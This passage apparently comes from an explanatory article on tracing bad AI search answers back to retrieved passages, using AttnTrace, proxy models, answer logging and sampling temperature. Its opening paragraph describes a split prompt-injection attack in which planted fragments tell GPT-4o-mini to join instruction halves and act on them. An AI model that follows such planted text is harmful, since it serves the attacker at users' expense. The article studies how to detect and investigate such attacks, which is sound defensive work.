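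A harder test used GPT-4o-mini and an attack split into four pieces. Two pieces each contained half of an instruction, and the other two told the model to find the halves, join them and act on the result. AttnTrace found 77% to 87% of the affected passages when it returned five passages, and 88% to 98% when it returned ten. So the method can work when no single passage contains the whole instruction. But text about joining strings still looks out of place in a Wikipedia article or a meeting transcript, and the researchers had to remove the user's own instruction to make the attack work.

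### Whether a proxy can trace a misreading

When a model misinterprets accurate passages, the mistake may be specific to that model. Suppose one passage gives the limit as 40 mg, another gives the starting dose as 20 mg, and the closed model wrongly adds them to answer "60 mg". A proxy that doesn't make this mistake might give "60 mg" a probability of 0.001 whatever the investigator removes. The scores would then be mostly noise, and the top-ranked passage could be irrelevant.

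Other misreadings should be easier to trace. A passage might say that hospital patients may receive 80 mg, while the closed model's answer recommends 80 mg for everyone. The proxy may still link the answer to that passage, even if it would not make the same mistake, because the answer and the passage both contain "80 mg".

AttriBoT's proxy models worked best when they came from the same family as the target model, but a closed model may have no open model in its family. A proxy also stores different information in its weights, so it can't show whether the closed model could have given the same answer without the retrieved documents.

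An investigator can't assume that a planted or mistaken page is behind every bad answer, because the model may have misread accurate pages. *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* (Petrova, 2026) reports an analysis in which one in nine claims in AI Overviews lacked support in the cited sources. Some of these claims may be true, and some may come from uncited pages or the model's memory rather than from misreading. *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (Forrester, 2026) describes how a system can merge true facts about different people or companies into a false statement about one of them. No page is wrong in such a case, and deleting one could remove accurate information about someone else.

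AttnTrace's proxy tests include only answers that followed planted text, so they don't show how well a proxy would handle these errors. Researchers could test this by collecting ordinary mistakes from a large open model, tracing them with that model, and checking whether a small proxy identifies the same passages. Until then, an investigator should first check whether the proxy makes the same mistake when it answers the question. If it doesn't, the investigator should trust its scores much less, though the shortlist may still be worth testing on the closed model.

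### The records an investigation needs

Nobody outside Google had the prompt behind the glue answer. A company investigating its own system can avoid this problem by saving a few things with every answer.

| Missing record | What becomes impossible or unreliable |
|---|---|
| The exact answer | Calculating its probability, or showing that a screenshot is genuine |
| The text of every passage | Testing the real context, because a missing passage can't get a score |
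| The order of the passages | Reproducing the answer, because some models answer differently when the order changes |
| The full prompt, including system instructions and earlier messages | Separating the effect of the passages from the effect of everything else |
| The model version | Repeating the test on the model that made the mistake |
| The sampling settings | Calculating how likely the system was to give this answer |
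| Any reasoning the model wrote first | Tracing a passage that affected the answer through the reasoning |

Links to the retrieved pages are a poor substitute for their text because pages change. Germain, for example, later updated his hot dog article. A link also doesn't show which part of a long page the system put in the prompt.

The instructions in a prompt can matter as much as the passages. In TracLLM's experiments, the prompt included the instruction that the answer "must come from contexts". If an investigator adds that line when reconstructing a prompt that lacked it, the model may rely more on the passages than it originally did, and an error that came from its memory might not recur. Leaving out such an instruction when the original prompt had it could make the passages seem less influential than they were.

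A product can keep its name while the system behind it changes, so it is easy to lose track of the model version. Google made more than a dozen technical improvements to AI Overviews in response to the errors of May 2024. Asking the same question afterwards tests the new system, and a correct answer is little evidence of why the old one failed.

An investigator who has only the answer can search the web for its wording, as people did with the glue advice. If they also have the passages, they can use a proxy model. To measure the passages' effect on the model that wrote the answer, they also need the rest of the prompt and access to the same version of that model.

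These records take little storage. Fifty passages of 100 words take up about 30 kilobytes, so a million answers need roughly 30 gigabytes before compression. Privacy is a harder problem, because prompts can contain medical questions or confidential files. A company could limit who can read the logs and delete them after a few months, but then it couldn't fully investigate an error that someone reported a year later.

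### Sampling and chance

Many systems draw each token at random, and a setting called temperature determines how strongly the draw favours the more probable tokens. At temperature T, the system raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results to add up to 1. At very low temperatures, it almost always picks the most probable token.

Suppose a system at temperature 1 answers "80 mg," and an investigator finds that this answer had a probability of 0.30 with a false leaflet in the prompt and 0.02 without it. The answer is fixed, so neither figure depends on a new random draw. The leaflet therefore made this answer 15 times as likely. But the prompt with the leaflet would have produced something else 70% of the time, so the leaflet didn't make the error inevitable. The investigator also can't be certain that the user would have got a different answer without the leaflet,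 because there was still a 2% chance of "80 mg."

Sometimes chance is the main explanation. Suppose all the leaflets correctly give 40 mg, and the model assigns 0.95 to "40", 0.03 to "80" and 0.02 to "20". About three users in 100 will get the answer 80 mg, even though no leaflet made it more likely. Looking for a false passage would be a waste of time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 would cut that share from 3% to about 0.1%.

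This is also why the investigator needs the sampling settings. At temperature 0.5, the model's ordinary probability of 0.03 would overstate how often users see "80" by a factor of about thirty, though it can still help compare passages.

With a closed model, the investigator may have to estimate these rates by asking the question again. Twenty new answers are usually enough to distinguish a rate of 0.30 from one of 0.02, since the expected counts are 6 and 0.4, but they can't rule out a rare error. An answer with a 2% chance of appearing has a 67% chance of being absent from all 20. Failing to reproduce a reported answer therefore doesn't show that the screenshot was fake, even if the system hasn't changed.

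Wang and colleagues found that the answering model's temperature had little effect on how well AttnTrace found planted instructions. However, their main tests used the most probable token for open models and a temperature of 0.001 for closed ones, so the models strongly favoured nearly all the answers they gave. It is less certain how well the methods trace unlikely answers.

In a longer answer, sampling one unlikely token can affect everything after it. Suppose a user asks whether 80 mg a day is safe, and the model writes, "Yes. The maximum is 80 mg." The word "Yes" may have had a probability of only 0.10, while "80" had a probability of 0.95 after "Yes". An investigator who scores only the second sentence could miss that "Yes" led to the error. Checking each token's probability would reveal this, and the investigator could then measure which passages made "Yes" more or less likely.
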